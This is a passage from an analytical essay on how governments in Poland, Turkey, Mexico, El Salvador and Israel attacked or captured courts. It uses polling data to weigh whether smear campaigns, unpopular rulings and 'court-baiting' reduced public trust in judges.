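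Many Poles already shared some of these complaints. Kubińska and Luining cite surveys by CBOS, a state-founded polling institute. In a 2013 survey, 51 percent named slow proceedings as the main problem with the justice system. In 2014, 29 percent said the weak vetting of people who had collaborated with the communist secret services was one of the worst failures since the end of communism.

Critics responded mainly on legal grounds. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that numerous expert bodies, and both Polish and European courts, found that the reforms violated the rule of law. An elected majority may change the law, but PiS acted as though it also had the votes to change the constitution, which it did not. The communist past was also a weak justification by then, because judges from that era were a shrinking group. Someone who became a judge at 28 in 1989 was 54 when PiS took power. Most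 of the changes affected who appoints, promotes and punishes judges, which does not reduce trial delays.

The public was unconvinced too. In a survey taken sometime between late 2017 and early 2020, CBOS asked people what they associated with the reforms. The most common answer was chaos (44 percent), followed by the politicisation of the judiciary (33 percent) and the fight against abuses within it (31 percent). Only 26 percent mentioned better-functioning courts, and 13 percent mentioned removing communist influence, which had been one of the party's main justifications.

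### The "Just Courts" advertisements and the smear campaign

PiS politicians attacked both courts and judges. Kaczyński called the Tribunal "the bastion of everything in Poland that is bad". The justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, said that the muzzle law protected democracy from a "judiocracy". Politicians also often called judges a "caste". The insult caught on partly because a judge had used the word herself. In 2016 Irena Kamińska, of the Supreme Administrative Court, told a congress of judges that they were "an extraordinary caste".

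In July 2017, after large protests, Duda vetoed two of the party's court bills. That September, billboards and television advertisements appeared across Poland under the slogan "Just Courts". The Polish National Foundation, which is funded by state-owned companies and whose official purpose is to promote Poland abroad, paid for the campaign. The advertisements described misconduct by individual judges, including one who had stolen sausage from a shop, and presented the reforms as the remedy.

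Even true stories about judges committing offences are poor evidence about the courts, because Poland has about 10,000 judges and a few will commit offences in any system. The stories also did not justify the government's bills, since disciplinary courts could already punish a judge for theft and the bills gave politicians more control over judges who had done nothing wrong. *The Average Citizen Vs. The Court* (2018), a study of Polish attitudes during the reforms, suggests that the campaign may help explain why protests shrank as the government passed more bills.

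The government also ran a less visible campaign. In August 2019 the news website Onet reported that a deputy justice minister, Łukasz Piebiak, had helped a woman spread damaging material about judges who opposed the reforms. One target was Krystian Markiewicz, who headed the judges' association Iustitia. Piebiak resigned the next day but called the allegations slander. Two years later, Bojarski still described organised hate campaigns against judges.

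A foundation with a neutral name or an anonymous account hides who is behind an attack, which is the information people in the American experiments used to discount critics they distrusted. Hiding the source would have helped PiS because Ziobro, its best-known critic of judges, had little credibility outside his own camp. In the same CBOS survey, 27 percent trusted Ziobro and 53 percent distrusted him, while 25 percent trusted the Supreme Court and 42 percent distrusted it. Nobody seems to have measured how much the advertisements or the smears changed people's minds, so the evidence has to come from polls about the courts.

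### Trust in courts since 2004

Two Polish pollsters have asked about trust in courts for years, but their questions and methods differ, so figures from one series should not be compared with figures from the other. The longer series is from CBOS and appears in Kujawski (2026), *Zaufanie społeczne*.

| CBOS survey | Trust courts | Distrust courts | Trust Constitutional Tribunal | Distrust Tribunal | Trust government |
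|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 31% | 60% | – | – | 21% |
| January 2008 | 59% | 29% | – | – | 56% |
| January 2012 | 45% | 44% | – | – | 39% |
| January 2016 | 45% | 42% | 37% | 36% | 38% |
| February 2018 | 33% | 50% | 24% | 50% | 44% |
| February 2020 | 42% | 45% | 40% | 37% | 46% |
| February 2022 | 33% | 53% | 22% | 60% | 32% |
| February 2024 | 39% | 45% | 21% | 61% | 43% |
| February 2026 | 37% | 51% | 21% | 61% | 32% |

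The other series is from the polling company IBRiS. The table combines figures from Notes from Poland and Polskie Radio's *Most Poles distrust courts as confidence erodes* (2025). The last column is 100 minus the trust and distrust figures.

| IBRiS survey | Trust courts | "Definitely" trust | Distrust courts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 12.9% | – | – |
| 2023 | 38% | 5.3% | 41% | 21% |
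| 2024 | 42% | – | 44% | 14% |
| September 2025 | 36% | 2.3% | 57% | 7% |

Whether Poles trust the courts less now than under PiS depends on the pollster and the years compared. IBRiS found much more distrust in 2025 than in 2023, when PiS left office. CBOS found slightly less distrust in 2026 than in 2022, when PiS was still in power.

In the IBRiS series, distrust rose by 16 points between 2023 and 2025, but trust fell by only two. Most of the rise in distrust matches a drop in the share of people who expressed neither. The courts seem to have lost few supporters on balance, while many people who had no clear view came to distrust them. However, few supporters still trusted the courts firmly.

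CBOS surveys about 1,000 people each time, so a change of about four or five points or more between two surveys is unlikely to be due to chance. The falls in trust of 12 points between 2016 and 2018 and nine points between 2020 and 2022 are both well beyond that. But in May 2020 CBOS began letting people choose between an interview in person, by phone or online. Trust in almost every institution fell between the 2020 and 2022 surveys, by seven points for the army, eight for the police and 11 for local authorities. The courts lost about as much as other institutions, so their fall needs no special explanation. Trust in the Tribunal fell by 18 points, twice as much as trust in the courts.

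These polls measure only trust, so they also cannot show whether people wanted to limit the courts' power. A Pole who distrusted the courts in 2018 might have been willing to let PiS control them, or might have distrusted them because PiS was already trying to control them.

### Whether the campaign turned people against judges

Between January 2016 and February 2018, trust in the courts fell by 12 points and trust in the Tribunal by 13, while trust in the government rose by six and trust in parliament by four. A general loss of faith in public institutions cannot explain this pattern, which is the strongest evidence that the campaign worked. The timing also fits, since the "Just Courts" advertisements appeared five months before the 2018 survey.

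Trust in the Tribunal and the ordinary courts fell almost equally, although by then PiS had controlled the Tribunal for more than a year and had only just begun its takeover of the ordinary courts. If capture alone had caused the decline, trust in the Tribunal should have fallen much further. This suggests that PiS's verbal attacks on judges also reduced trust. But in the summer of 2017, protesters and opposition politicians were warning that judges were about to lose their independence. Anyone who believed these warnings had a reason to trust the courts less, even though the warnings were meant to protect the courts.

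A national average cannot distinguish these reactions. Suppose PiS's supporters and its opponents each make up 40 percent of the public. If the campaign persuades 30 percent of the supporters to stop trusting the courts, trust falls by

0.40 × 30 = 12 points

If 30 percent of the opponents stop trusting the courts because they fear that PiS now runs them, trust also falls by 12 points, the drop CBOS recorded. In the first case the party has won support for its takeover, while in the second it has provoked people who want the takeover undone. Telling the two cases apart would require surveys that followed the same people over time, and Kubińska and Luining warn that no such data exist for the Tribunal.

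Trust in the ombudsman, an official who defends citizens' rights and often criticised the government's laws, also fell by nine points over the same two years. Opponents of PiS had little reason to turn against him, so the fall suggests that some government supporters were becoming wary of anyone who stood in its way. This evidence is weak, however, because distrust of him rose by only two points and most of the change was towards the answer "hard to say".

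Whatever caused trust in the courts to fall 12 points in 2018, nine of those points had returned by February 2020, although the attacks had continued and parliament had just passed the muzzle law. The effect of the advertisements may have faded, or the exposure of the smear campaign may have won judges some sympathy, but the polls cannot show which.

Poles' opinions of judges themselves fit less well with the idea that the campaign succeeded. *Społeczna ocena wymiaru sprawiedliwości* (Feliksiak and Kujawski 2026), a CBOS report from August 2026, compares survey answers going back to before PiS took power. The last column of the table covers only people who had dealt with a court in the previous five years, or whose family or friends had.

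| CBOS survey | Justice system works badly | Negative view of judges | The court they dealt with did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 61% | 23% | 48% |
| February 2017 | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| June 2022 | 55% | – | 49% |
| June 2026 | 61% | 23% | 51% |

Politicians had spent years calling judges a caste, and money from state companies had paid for advertisements about crimes by judges. Yet the share of Poles with a negative view of judges was the same in 2026 as in 2012. In both years, about half the public had neither a positive nor a negative view. When Feliksiak and Kujawski asked people to name up to three problems with the justice system in their own words, only 4 percent mentioned judges' incompetence, impunity or neglect of their duties.

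Although the average held steady, opinion may have split by party. In 2026, 37 percent of PiS voters had a negative view of judges and 12 percent a positive one. Among voters for Civic Coalition, the party of the current prime minister, Donald Tusk, 10 percent had a negative view and 36 percent a positive one. If the two groups' views were closer in 2012, the campaign may have lowered judges' standing among PiS voters while a backlash raised it among Civic Coalition voters. But PiS voters may also have disliked judges all along, which would explain why the party targeted judges.

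The campaign could have succeeded on the party's own terms without changing the national average. PiS needed its voters to tolerate the takeover, and in 2019 it won 43.6 percent of the vote, more than in 2015. Kubińska and Luining call this a relative success and argue that the party persuaded its supporters to see the capture of the courts as an overdue repair, so few saw it as a threat. Voters may also have stayed with PiS for other reasons and cared less about judges.

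### Distrust from slow courts

Many Poles already had a poor opinion of the justice system when PiS took office. In December 2012, under a government led by Tusk's party, 61 percent said it worked badly, the same share as in June 2026. In 2005 the share was even higher, at 69 percent. Distrust of the courts was also higher in 2004 than in any CBOS trust survey since.

Poles' most common complaint about the courts is delay. In 2026, 38 percent named slow proceedings as one of the main problems, compared with 18 percent who named the politicisation of the courts and 10 percent who named unjust verdicts. Among people who had had a bad experience with the courts, or were close to someone who had, about half gave delay as the reason. PiS could exploit this complaint because it already existed, and eight years of the party's reforms did not remove it.

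Slow courts explain the usually low ratings better than they explain changes in those ratings. In all four surveys, between 48 and 51 percent of people who had dealt with a court said it had done badly. Over the same period, the share of all Poles who thought the justice system worked badly fell by ten points and then rose by ten. Since people's direct experience of courts hardly changed, something else must have changed their opinion of the system.

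News coverage is one likely source of these opinions. Half of Poles say their views of courts and judges come mainly from television and newspapers, and only 15 percent say personal experience. People with recent court contact are also less negative. Of this group, 43 percent said the court had done well, while 26 percent of the whole public said the same of the justice system. One question is about a particular court and the other about the whole system, but the gap suggests that politicians and the media could have a large influence on opinion.

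Delay is also harder to separate from politics now than it was in 2012. Markiewicz told the newspaper Rzeczpospolita in 2025 that cases were taking longer on average. If litigants can challenge a ruling because of how the judge was appointed, a political dispute can slow the courts. Some people who complain about delay may therefore be describing a result of the takeover.

### The Tribunal and the abortion ruling

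The Constitutional Tribunal is a better test of capture, because PiS controlled it completely and CBOS asked about it repeatedly. Kubińska and Luining compare two episodes, the takeover of 2015–16 and the Tribunal's abortion ruling of October 2020. They point out that PiS first had to make people distrust the old Tribunal so that it could replace the judges, and then make them trust the new one so that its rulings would lend authority to government policy.

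During the takeover, opinions of the Tribunal worsened overall but depended heavily on party. Once Przyłębska was in charge, PiS voters rated it better than opposition voters did. By February 2020, 40 percent of Poles trusted the captured court, slightly more than the 37 percent who had in January 2016, near the start of the takeover. Losses among the government's opponents and gains among its supporters may have roughly cancelled out, as in the American examples of net effects, though with the parties' roles reversed.

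Then the Tribunal ruled that abortion was unconstitutional in cases of severe and irreversible fetal abnormality. A bill to restrict abortion had failed in 2016 after mass protests, and PiS politicians helped bring the case, which achieved part of what the bill had sought. The government wanted judges to adopt an unpopular policy for it, which is the opposite of court-baiting. Hundreds of thousands of people protested despite pandemic restrictions, and the government waited three months to publish the ruling. The table gives CBOS poll ratings of the Tribunal's work, from figures in Kubińska and Luining.

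| Survey | Good | Bad | No clear opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| September 2020 | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| November 2020 | 20% | 59% | 21% |

A single ruling raised the share of Poles critical of the Tribunal by 26 points within weeks, more than the 21 points added over five years of takeover and argument. A fall in the share with no opinion matched most of this increase. Many Poles had apparently paid the Tribunal little attention until it made a decision that could affect their own families. In a 2021 poll for the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza, 67 percent rejected the ruling and 24 percent supported it.

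Kubińska and Luining conclude that people judge a court mainly by whether its decisions fit their values, and much less by the legal safeguards of its independence. A party can therefore weaken those safeguards without much backlash from its voters, as long as the court does nothing they hate. They also conclude that PiS voters lost trust in the Tribunal, but the evidence is indirect because their figures for those voters after the ruling measure views on abortion rather than trust. In 2021, 64 percent supported access under certain conditions, up from 52 percent a year earlier.

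The ruling alone does not explain the reaction either. The public might have been less angry, or angry for less time, if judges it saw as independent had made a similar decision. PiS politicians defended the ruling by citing a 1997 decision in which the Tribunal struck down a law that allowed abortion for women in difficult circumstances. Capture may have harmed the Tribunal later, by leaving it without a reputation for independence when it needed one. Trust in the Tribunal had not recovered by 2026, much as Democrats' opinion of the US Supreme Court has not recovered since *Dobbs*.

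Belief that judges in general are independent also fell. In February 2017, 24 percent of Poles thought judges were always or mostly free from outside pressure, and by June 2022 only 17 percent did. Most of the shift was to the answer that judges are sometimes independent and sometimes not, which rose from 38 to 49 percent. The decline fits the capture explanation better than the campaign one, since the campaign's usual complaint was that judges were too independent.

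### The disputed repair

Tusk took office in December 2023 promising to undo the takeover, but two presidents aligned with PiS blocked much of his government's effort. In 2024 Duda refused to sign bills overhauling the Tribunal, and in February 2026 his successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill to restore the legitimacy of the National Council, according to Notes from Poland (2026). The legal status of about 3,000 judges appointed on the Council's nomination since 2017, and of their rulings, is uncertain. The government has also failed to keep some promises it could have kept, such as separating the justice minister's job from the chief prosecutor's.

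Where it could not change the law, the government replaced court presidents and prosecutors by other means, some legally doubtful. Tusk admitted that he might sometimes take steps "not fully compliant with the law" and blamed the legal chaos that PiS had left. His government does not recognise the Tribunal's rulings. It has much stronger legal grounds for this than PiS had for ignoring the old Tribunal, because the current one includes judges whom PiS appointed unlawfully. But its leaders are still telling supporters that it is acceptable to disregard a court.

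The government and the camp around PiS now each reject as illegitimate judges and judicial bodies that the other side accepts. This gives voters on each side a reason to distrust part of the system, and could explain why so many of the people without an opinion in the IBRiS polls became critics after the change of government. In CBOS's 2026 survey, 72 percent of PiS voters and 71 percent of voters for the far-right Confederation said the justice system worked badly. So did 53 percent of voters for Civic Coalition, which was trying to repair the system.

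The disputed effort to repair the courts is therefore a good but incomplete explanation for the latest fall in confidence. Trust in many other institutions also fell between 2024 and 2026, by 11 points for the government and nine for parliament, compared with two for the courts. When people named problems in 2026, 9 percent mentioned the crises over the National Council, the Tribunal and the appointment of judges. Adding everyone who mentioned politicisation brings the share to at most 27 percent, below the 38 percent who mentioned delay.

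The dispute over the Tribunal escalated in autumn 2026. Nawrocki had invited only three of the eight judges chosen by the current parliament to take their oath, and the others recited it without him. A poll in Rzeczpospolita's *Politycy nie przekonali Polaków w sporze o TK* (2026) found that 32.7 percent of Poles thought neither the president nor the prime minister was right. On October 30, Judge Anna Korwin-Piotrowska suspended the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a PiS-era appointee, and took charge. Nawrocki accused Tusk of a forced takeover (The Straits Times, *Poland's president accuses Tusk of forced takeover of country's top court*, 2026).

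A few days later, 30 percent of Poles sided with the judges who had suspended Święczkowski and 21 percent sided with him. About half chose neither side or had no opinion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o TK. Polacy wskazali, kogo popierają* (2026). Among Civic Coalition voters, 72 percent backed the new leadership, but only 44 percent of PiS voters backed the old one.

Opinions about who should run the Tribunal hardly predicted trust in it. In the same poll, 41 percent of PiS voters and 37 percent of Civic Coalition voters said they trusted it. Some may have been thinking of Święczkowski's Tribunal and others of Korwin-Piotrowska's. Later in November, Gazeta.pl's *PSL chce resetu Trybunału Konstytucyjnego. Sondaż pokazuje, co sądzą Polacy* reported on a proposal by PSL, a smaller party in the governing coalition, to "reset" the Tribunal. The public was again almost evenly divided, with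 44.2 percent in favour and 47.7 percent against.

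## Leaders who provoke court rulings: Turkey, Mexico, El Salvador and Israel

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal turned much of the public against itself by imposing an abortion policy that most people disliked. A leader who wants to weaken an independent court can try to provoke a similar reaction by forcing it to block a popular policy. O'Donohue (2025), in *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts*, calls this tactic court-baiting. He argues that it has worked in several countries, and that organised protest protects courts better than favourable polls do.

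### How court-baiting works

A leader adopts a policy that is popular but very likely illegal. When a court rules against it, he accuses the judges of obstructing the will of the people. If enough voters agree, he can ask them for the power to overhaul the courts.

The judges have no good choice. Allowing the policy shows that the law does not bind the government, but blocking it angers most of the public and reduces specific support for the court. The leader then tries to turn that disappointment into a willingness to curb the court, which would be a loss of diffuse support.

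O'Donohue gives two reasons why voters go along with this. The first is that most people care more about issues such as crime, immigration and the economy than about checks and balances. The second is that they feel more strongly about their president or party than about courts, which they seldom think about. The first reason implies that even voters who dislike the leader may stop supporting a court over a policy they want, while the second implies that the leader's opponents should keep supporting the court almost regardless of the policy.

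Showing that events happened in this order is easier than showing that a leader planned them. A government may pass a popular law because its voters want it, lose in court and complain about the judges without having sought the ruling. That doubt applies to all the cases below, and to the US deportation cases that Democracy Docket's *Trump's New Plan to Undermine Judges* describes as court-baiting.

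### Turkey's headscarf ruling

When Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister in 2003, his Justice and Development Party (AKP) was religiously conservative and Turkey's judges were firmly secular. In an article for The Atlantic, O'Donohue calls what followed a "textbook example" of court-baiting. AlterNet's *'Destructive': Harvard political scientist lays out 'playbook' for Trump's attack on courts* quotes the article at length. O'Donohue writes that in Erdoğan's first term the courts issued dozens of decisions limiting the government's influence over secular state institutions. They had also repeatedly upheld a ban on headscarves at universities.

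The ban was unpopular. In a 2007 survey by the polling company KONDA, 78 percent of Turks said universities should allow headscarves, according to WWRN's *Poll finds Turks oppose headscarf ban in universities*. In KONDA's report, only 16.7 percent regarded the türban, the style of headscarf at the centre of the dispute, as a sign of hostility to secularism. Even in households where women did not cover their heads, 52 percent did not see it that way.

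In February 2008, Turkey's parliament amended the constitution's articles on equality and education to end the headscarf ban. An opposition nationalist party supported the change, which received 411 votes. On June 5 the Constitutional Court annulled the amendments, with nine of its 11 judges in favour. The court reasoned that lifting the ban "indirectly changes and makes nonfunctional the basic features of the republic", as JURIST's *Turkish Constitutional Court publishes decision on headscarf ban* (2008) reports.

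The AKP and its sympathisers responded much as O'Donohue's account would predict. One AKP member of parliament said the decision revealed a "judiciary oligarchy", according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Turkish Constitutional Court Upholds Headscarf Ban* (2008). *The Turkish Constitutional Court and Civil Liberties*, from SETA, a think tank sympathetic to the government, accuses the court of disregarding the popular will and urges parliament to change the court's powers and composition.

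However, the policy was not clearly illegal. The constitution allowed the court to review amendments only on procedural grounds, and the court's rapporteur had advised it to dismiss the case for that reason. Human Rights Watch, in *Turkey* (2008), argued that the ban violated freedom of religion and discriminated against women. Roznai and Yolcu (2012), in *An unconstitutional constitutional amendment*, call the decision important and controversial. Court-baiting requires only that the ruling be predictable, and this one was, since these judges had always defended the ban. A ruling with weak legal grounds may even suit a leader better, because his complaint about the judges will then be partly true.

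It is also uncertain whether Erdoğan wanted a confrontation. After winning the 2007 election with 47 percent of the vote, the AKP promised a new constitution but then promoted only the headscarf amendments, which were popular and likely to provoke the court. But provoking the court was very risky. The chief prosecutor was trying to have the AKP outlawed, and he cited the amendments as key evidence, according to DW's *No Headscarves* (2008). That July the court came within one vote of banning the party.

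In September 2010, 58 percent of voters approved a package of 26 constitutional amendments. The package enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 permanent judges to 17 and the board that appoints and promotes judges from seven members to 22. O'Donohue writes that Erdoğan won widespread support for this overhaul by attacking the headscarf ruling. The referendum is weak evidence that his attacks had this effect, because it came more than two years after the ruling and voters had to accept or reject the whole package, which also strengthened privacy and collective bargaining rights and limited military courts. The AKP's campaign urged Turks to overturn the legacy of the 1980 military coup, according to the Financial Times' *Europe Must React to Turkey's Vote* (2010).

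MERIP's *Unpacking Turkey's Court-Packing Referendum* (2010) suggests that the changes to the courts might have passed on their own. Judges had supported the military and had closed parties popular with religious conservatives and Kurds, so many of these voters may have considered the courts antidemocratic. In that case, the grievance Erdoğan used was much older and broader than one headscarf ruling.

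MERIP also called the charge of court-packing largely baseless. Four of the six additional permanent seats went to judges who were already alternates, and judges and lawyers nominated the candidates for the other two. I-CONnect's *Turkey's New Majoritarian Difficulty* disagreed, warning that the larger court could be packed over time. That warning seems more plausible now, since Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom* uses Turkey as an example of a country with politically controlled courts. The larger court may not be the only reason for that control, because the government also dismissed thousands of judges after a failed coup in 2016.

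People could vote to change Turkey's courts without opposing democracy. *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (O'Donohue, 2026) argues that judges who are independent of the government can still damage democracy when one group controls their selection. MERIP similarly describes senior judges in Turkey's old system promoting people who thought as they did. The 58 percent who voted for change may therefore include some Turks who wanted more democratic courts and others who simply wanted courts that would stop obstructing Erdoğan.

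### Mexico's National Guard and the election of judges

The illegality is clearer in Mexico. Under the constitution, the National Guard, created in 2019, was a civilian security force. In 2022 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's allies in Congress passed an ordinary law that put the army in charge of it. The Supreme Court struck down that law in April 2023 and, soon afterwards, his changes to the election rules. López Obrador accused the judges of serving a corrupt elite. He asked voters to give his party, Morena, and its allies the two-thirds majority they needed to amend the constitution so that Mexicans could elect their judges.

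In June 2024 Andrés Manuel López Obrador's chosen successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, won Mexico's presidency with about 60 percent of the vote. The governing coalition won just over half the votes for the lower house but more than two thirds of the seats. In September, Congress amended the constitution to make every judge, including Supreme Court justices, stand for election. A second amendment put the National Guard under the army, which an ordinary law had failed to do.

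O'Donohue says that López Obrador won a mandate for curbing the judiciary by attacking rulings like the one on the National Guard. O'Donohue cites no polls about the Court, so his claim depends on the election result. López Obrador had campaigned openly for the change, so his party, Morena, could fairly claim a mandate. But his government had also raised the minimum wage and expanded pensions, and many Morena voters may have had no strong opinion about judges.

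When Mexicans first elected judges in June 2025, only 13 percent voted (World Democracy Monitor, 2026), compared with about 60 percent in the general election a year earlier. World Democracy Monitor treats the low turnout as evidence that civil society had become demobilised. The opposition's call for a boycott and the long ballots full of unfamiliar names may also have kept voters away. Even so, turnout this low suggests that there was no strong popular demand to elect judges.

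A leader may not need that demand. Suppose 55 percent of voters support a governing party because of its economic policies. If a tenth of them dislike its plans for the courts but vote for it anyway, the party keeps all 55 percent. It would lose its majority only if that tenth cared enough about the courts to vote for someone else:

55 × (1 − 0.10) = 49.5 percent

O'Donohue's phrase for such people is "policy voters first and democracy voters second".

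### El Salvador's two polls

El Salvador seems to provide the most dramatic evidence that public support for courts is shallow. In 2018, 83 percent of Salvadorans said that even in very difficult times it was "not justified" for a president to dissolve the highest court. In what O'Donohue calls a "stunning about-face", over 70 percent supported President Nayib Bukele's dismissal of constitutional judges in 2021.

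The two questions were about different acts, as the next table shows. The table is based on O'Donohue's descriptions of the questions, and he paraphrases the second without quoting it.

| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 83% said "not justified" | Over 70% in support |
| The act | Dissolving the highest court | Dismissing the constitutional judges and the attorney general |
| The court afterwards | Gone | Still there, with new judges |
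| The president | Any president | Bukele |
| Timing | Hypothetical | Already done |

Every difference makes the 2021 dismissals easier to support. A person could consistently oppose abolishing a court and favour replacing its judges. The dismissed judges made up one chamber of the Supreme Court. The new legislature, in which Bukele's party had just won a large majority, formally voted them out. The second question also covered the attorney general, so it could have drawn support from people who mainly wanted him gone.

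Even so, the figures imply that many people gave answers that pull in opposite directions. If both polls were accurate and the population had stayed the same, the smallest possible share of Salvadorans who held both views is

83 + 70 − 100 = 53 percent

That is almost two thirds of the people who had objected to dissolving the court. The comparison cannot show how many of them changed their minds about judicial independence, because some never saw the dismissals as a threat to it. Either way, supporting a court in principle did not lead most people to object when a president they liked removed its judges.

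The dismissals followed rulings against parts of Bukele's pandemic lockdown, including the detention of people who broke it. He refused to comply and accused the judges of endangering lives. The sequence resembles court-baiting, but the pandemic gave the government other reasons for a strict lockdown. The case supports O'Donohue's second reason, loyalty to a leader, more than his first, because so many people supported the dismissals themselves and not only the disputed policy.

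### How people react to the ruling itself

In each of these countries, a ruling and an attack on the judges happened close together, so polls cannot show whether people were reacting to the ruling or the attack. Two studies come closer to measuring the effect of the ruling.

*Trust in the Judiciary and Partisan Reactions to Judicial Checks* (Gandur 2025) studies two court rulings in Argentina that happened to fall during a regional survey. In May 2013, allies of President Cristina Fernández passed a law to let voters elect most members of the Judicial Council, which helps select and remove federal judges. She said the aim was to democratise the judiciary, while the opposition saw an attempt to pack it. A lower-court judge ruled against the law on June 11, and the Supreme Court did the same on June 18. The survey, Latinobarómetro, was interviewing 1,200 Argentines throughout June.

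Gandur compared people interviewed before the first ruling with people interviewed after each one. The table shows the change in the share who had "some" or "a lot" of trust in the judiciary. The ranges come from different ways of adjusting for differences between the groups.

| | After the lower-court ruling | After the Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Government supporters | down 27–32 points | down 24–37 points |
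| Opposition supporters | no clear change | up 25–30 points |

These are very large changes for a few days. They may be somewhat exaggerated, since Gandur had to leave out everyone without a party, which made the groups much smaller. People interviewed later were also better educated, but he adjusted for this. Trust in other institutions, such as the police and the church, mostly did not change. The rulings, or something that accompanied them, therefore probably affected trust in judges.

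Opposite changes in trust among government and opposition supporters could have left the national average unchanged, as in the American examples. But Gandur also found that people with no party lost trust after the rulings, which would have lowered the average unless opposition supporters greatly outnumbered government supporters.

The elections to the council never took place. The study cannot separate the effect of the rulings from the effect of what politicians said about them. Fernández's chief of staff called the Supreme Court's decision an "affront to the Argentinian people", and the main newspapers put both rulings on their front pages. The effects also appeared larger among people who often read newspapers, although that result was imprecise. The survey measured only trust, and only for the rest of June, so it provides little evidence about whether Argentines became more willing to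 curb the courts or how long the change lasted.

A 2026 paper describes an August 2019 experiment in which 1,437 White Americans and a separate sample of 1,171 Latinos read a few sentences about an invented judge. No politician attacked anyone in these texts. Some participants read that the judge had let states fly the Confederate flag on public property, and others read that he had let states ban it. Two comparison groups read about less divisive rulings, one requiring insurers to cover people with existing medical conditions and the other letting states rename bridges and roads.

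Respondents then rated seven ways in which state lawmakers might respond, such as fining the judge, making him resign, investigating his family's finances or ignoring his decision. The answers formed a scale from 0 (every penalty is inappropriate) to 1. The next table gives the averages, some of which are calculated from other reported results. "Racial liberals" and "racial conservatives" are the bottom and top thirds of respondents on a standard scale of resentment towards Black Americans.

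| Ruling | White racial liberals | White racial conservatives | All Latinos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers must cover existing conditions | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| States may rename bridges and roads | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| States may fly the flag | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| States may ban the flag | 0.18–0.30 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.36–0.38 |

Among White respondents, racial liberals were harshest towards the judge who allowed the flag, and racial conservatives were harshest towards the judges who allowed a ban. The pattern was similar within each party. People also thought a judge was more biased when they disagreed with his ruling. The researcher varied the judge's name to signal his race, but this made little difference to how harshly White respondents as a whole would treat him. Most averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so a disliked ruling weakened people's opposition to punishing a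 judge but didn't lead most of them to support it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which ruling is used for comparison. Latinos were as willing to punish a judge for a decision about naming bridges as for one allowing the Confederate flag. The flag rulings also had no clear effect on White respondents overall when compared with the bridge ruling, although racial conservatives still reacted to most of the bans. The popular insurance ruling may have protected its judge more than the flag rulings harmed theirs. This would still support O'Donohue's first reason, since people seem readier to defend a judge whose decision they like.

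The judges' statements are also a problem. Judges in the comparison groups said their decisions were consistent with federal law. But one flag judge praised lawmakers for wanting to fly "a symbol of culture and heritage", while the others called the flag "a symbol of hate and disunion" and urged lawmakers to remove it. A respondent might reasonably think these judges were acting like politicians. A version in which the flag judges gave only legal reasons would better test how people react to a ruling they dislike.

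Party loyalty as an explanation fits the Argentine results well, because who sits on a judicial council affects few people's daily lives. The flag experiment shows that people can also become more tolerant of punishing a judge without a leader's prompting. Neither study measured how much effect a leader's attack has beyond that of the ruling itself, and the attack is the part of court-baiting that the leader controls most directly.

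### Israel's protests and the case for mobilisation

In January 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced a plan to give his coalition control over choosing judges and to let parliament override Supreme Court rulings. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, groups Israel with Hungary and Poland as countries where governments tried to curb courts after unfavourable decisions. O'Donohue says Erdoğan and López Obrador first set up a fight over one popular policy. Netanyahu did not, and Israelis were arguing about the courts themselves.

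The opposition was large and well organised. Trade unions and technology executives joined months of protests, law firms and law professors condemned the plan, and economists warned that it would damage the economy. Military reservists threatened not to serve. In March the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, publicly called on the government to suspend the plan. Netanyahu dismissed him, which set off larger protests and a general strike. Netanyahu then suspended the plan. In July parliament passed one part of the plan, a law stopping judges from overturning government decisions for being unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck that law down in January 2024 by eight votes to seven.

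O'Donohue argues that the protests helped other people stand up to Netanyahu but did not change his mind. The evidence for this is good in Gallant's case, because he broke with the government while reservists were threatening not to report for duty. O'Donohue also says that the protests gave the Supreme Court greater legitimacy to strike down the law. That is harder to establish, since the judges might have ruled the same way without the protests.

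He concludes that mobilisation protects courts much better than public opinion does. One good reason to agree is that a strike or a refusal to serve requires commitment and makes governing harder, whereas a poll counts casual answers and deep convictions equally. The 83 percent of Salvadorans who objected to dissolving their highest court had expressed that view only in a poll.

Mobilisation depends partly on public opinion, because people seldom strike for a court they do not support. Israel and El Salvador also differed in more than the size of their protests. Bukele was very popular and had a large legislative majority, while Netanyahu had a narrow majority in a deeply divided country. A fairer test would compare countries where the public held similar views of the courts but people organised in only some of them.

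O'Donohue's other example, Brazil, shows how closely political organisation and what most voters want are connected. President Jair Bolsonaro had threatened to impeach judges, defy a judge's rulings and close the highest court, and a coalition of parties came together to defeat him in the 2022 election. The coalition's organisation mattered, but Bolsonaro lost by less than two percentage points, and he would have won if one voter in a hundred had switched to him.

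*How Courts Survive Democratic Backsliding* compares 25 cases in which elected leaders weakened democracy. According to the *Journal of Democracy*, which published the essay in October 2026, judicial independence survived only where legislators, protesters and international institutions were ready to defend it. This suggests that courts need allies, but allies are not always enough. Protesters and European courts supported Poland's judges, yet the takeover continued. Public opinion matters here too, because legislators have to win elections.

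Protesters also find it hard to keep going for years, whereas a government can wait. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, many Israelis put the war ahead of restraining Netanyahu. *Israel's Slide into Competitive Authoritarianism* argues that under him Israel still holds contested elections but tilts them in the government's favour. In March 2025, parliament passed a law giving politicians more influence over the choice of judges, one of the main aims of the plan that protesters had stopped two years earlier.

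## European and American experiments on whether voters defend courts

Many theories of judicial power assume that politicians lose votes when they attack a respected court. The political scientist Georg Vanberg calls public support a "shield" for judges because governments expect to lose more from a public backlash than they would gain by disciplining a court.

How well public support protects a court depends on two things. The public must keep its good opinion of the court after hearing an attack (lasting support), and voters must turn against the attacker (electoral punishment). The earlier experiments with criticism of the US Supreme Court mostly tested lasting support. A court can keep that support and still be unprotected if its supporters vote for the attacker anyway.

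### Czech judges as an unelected elite

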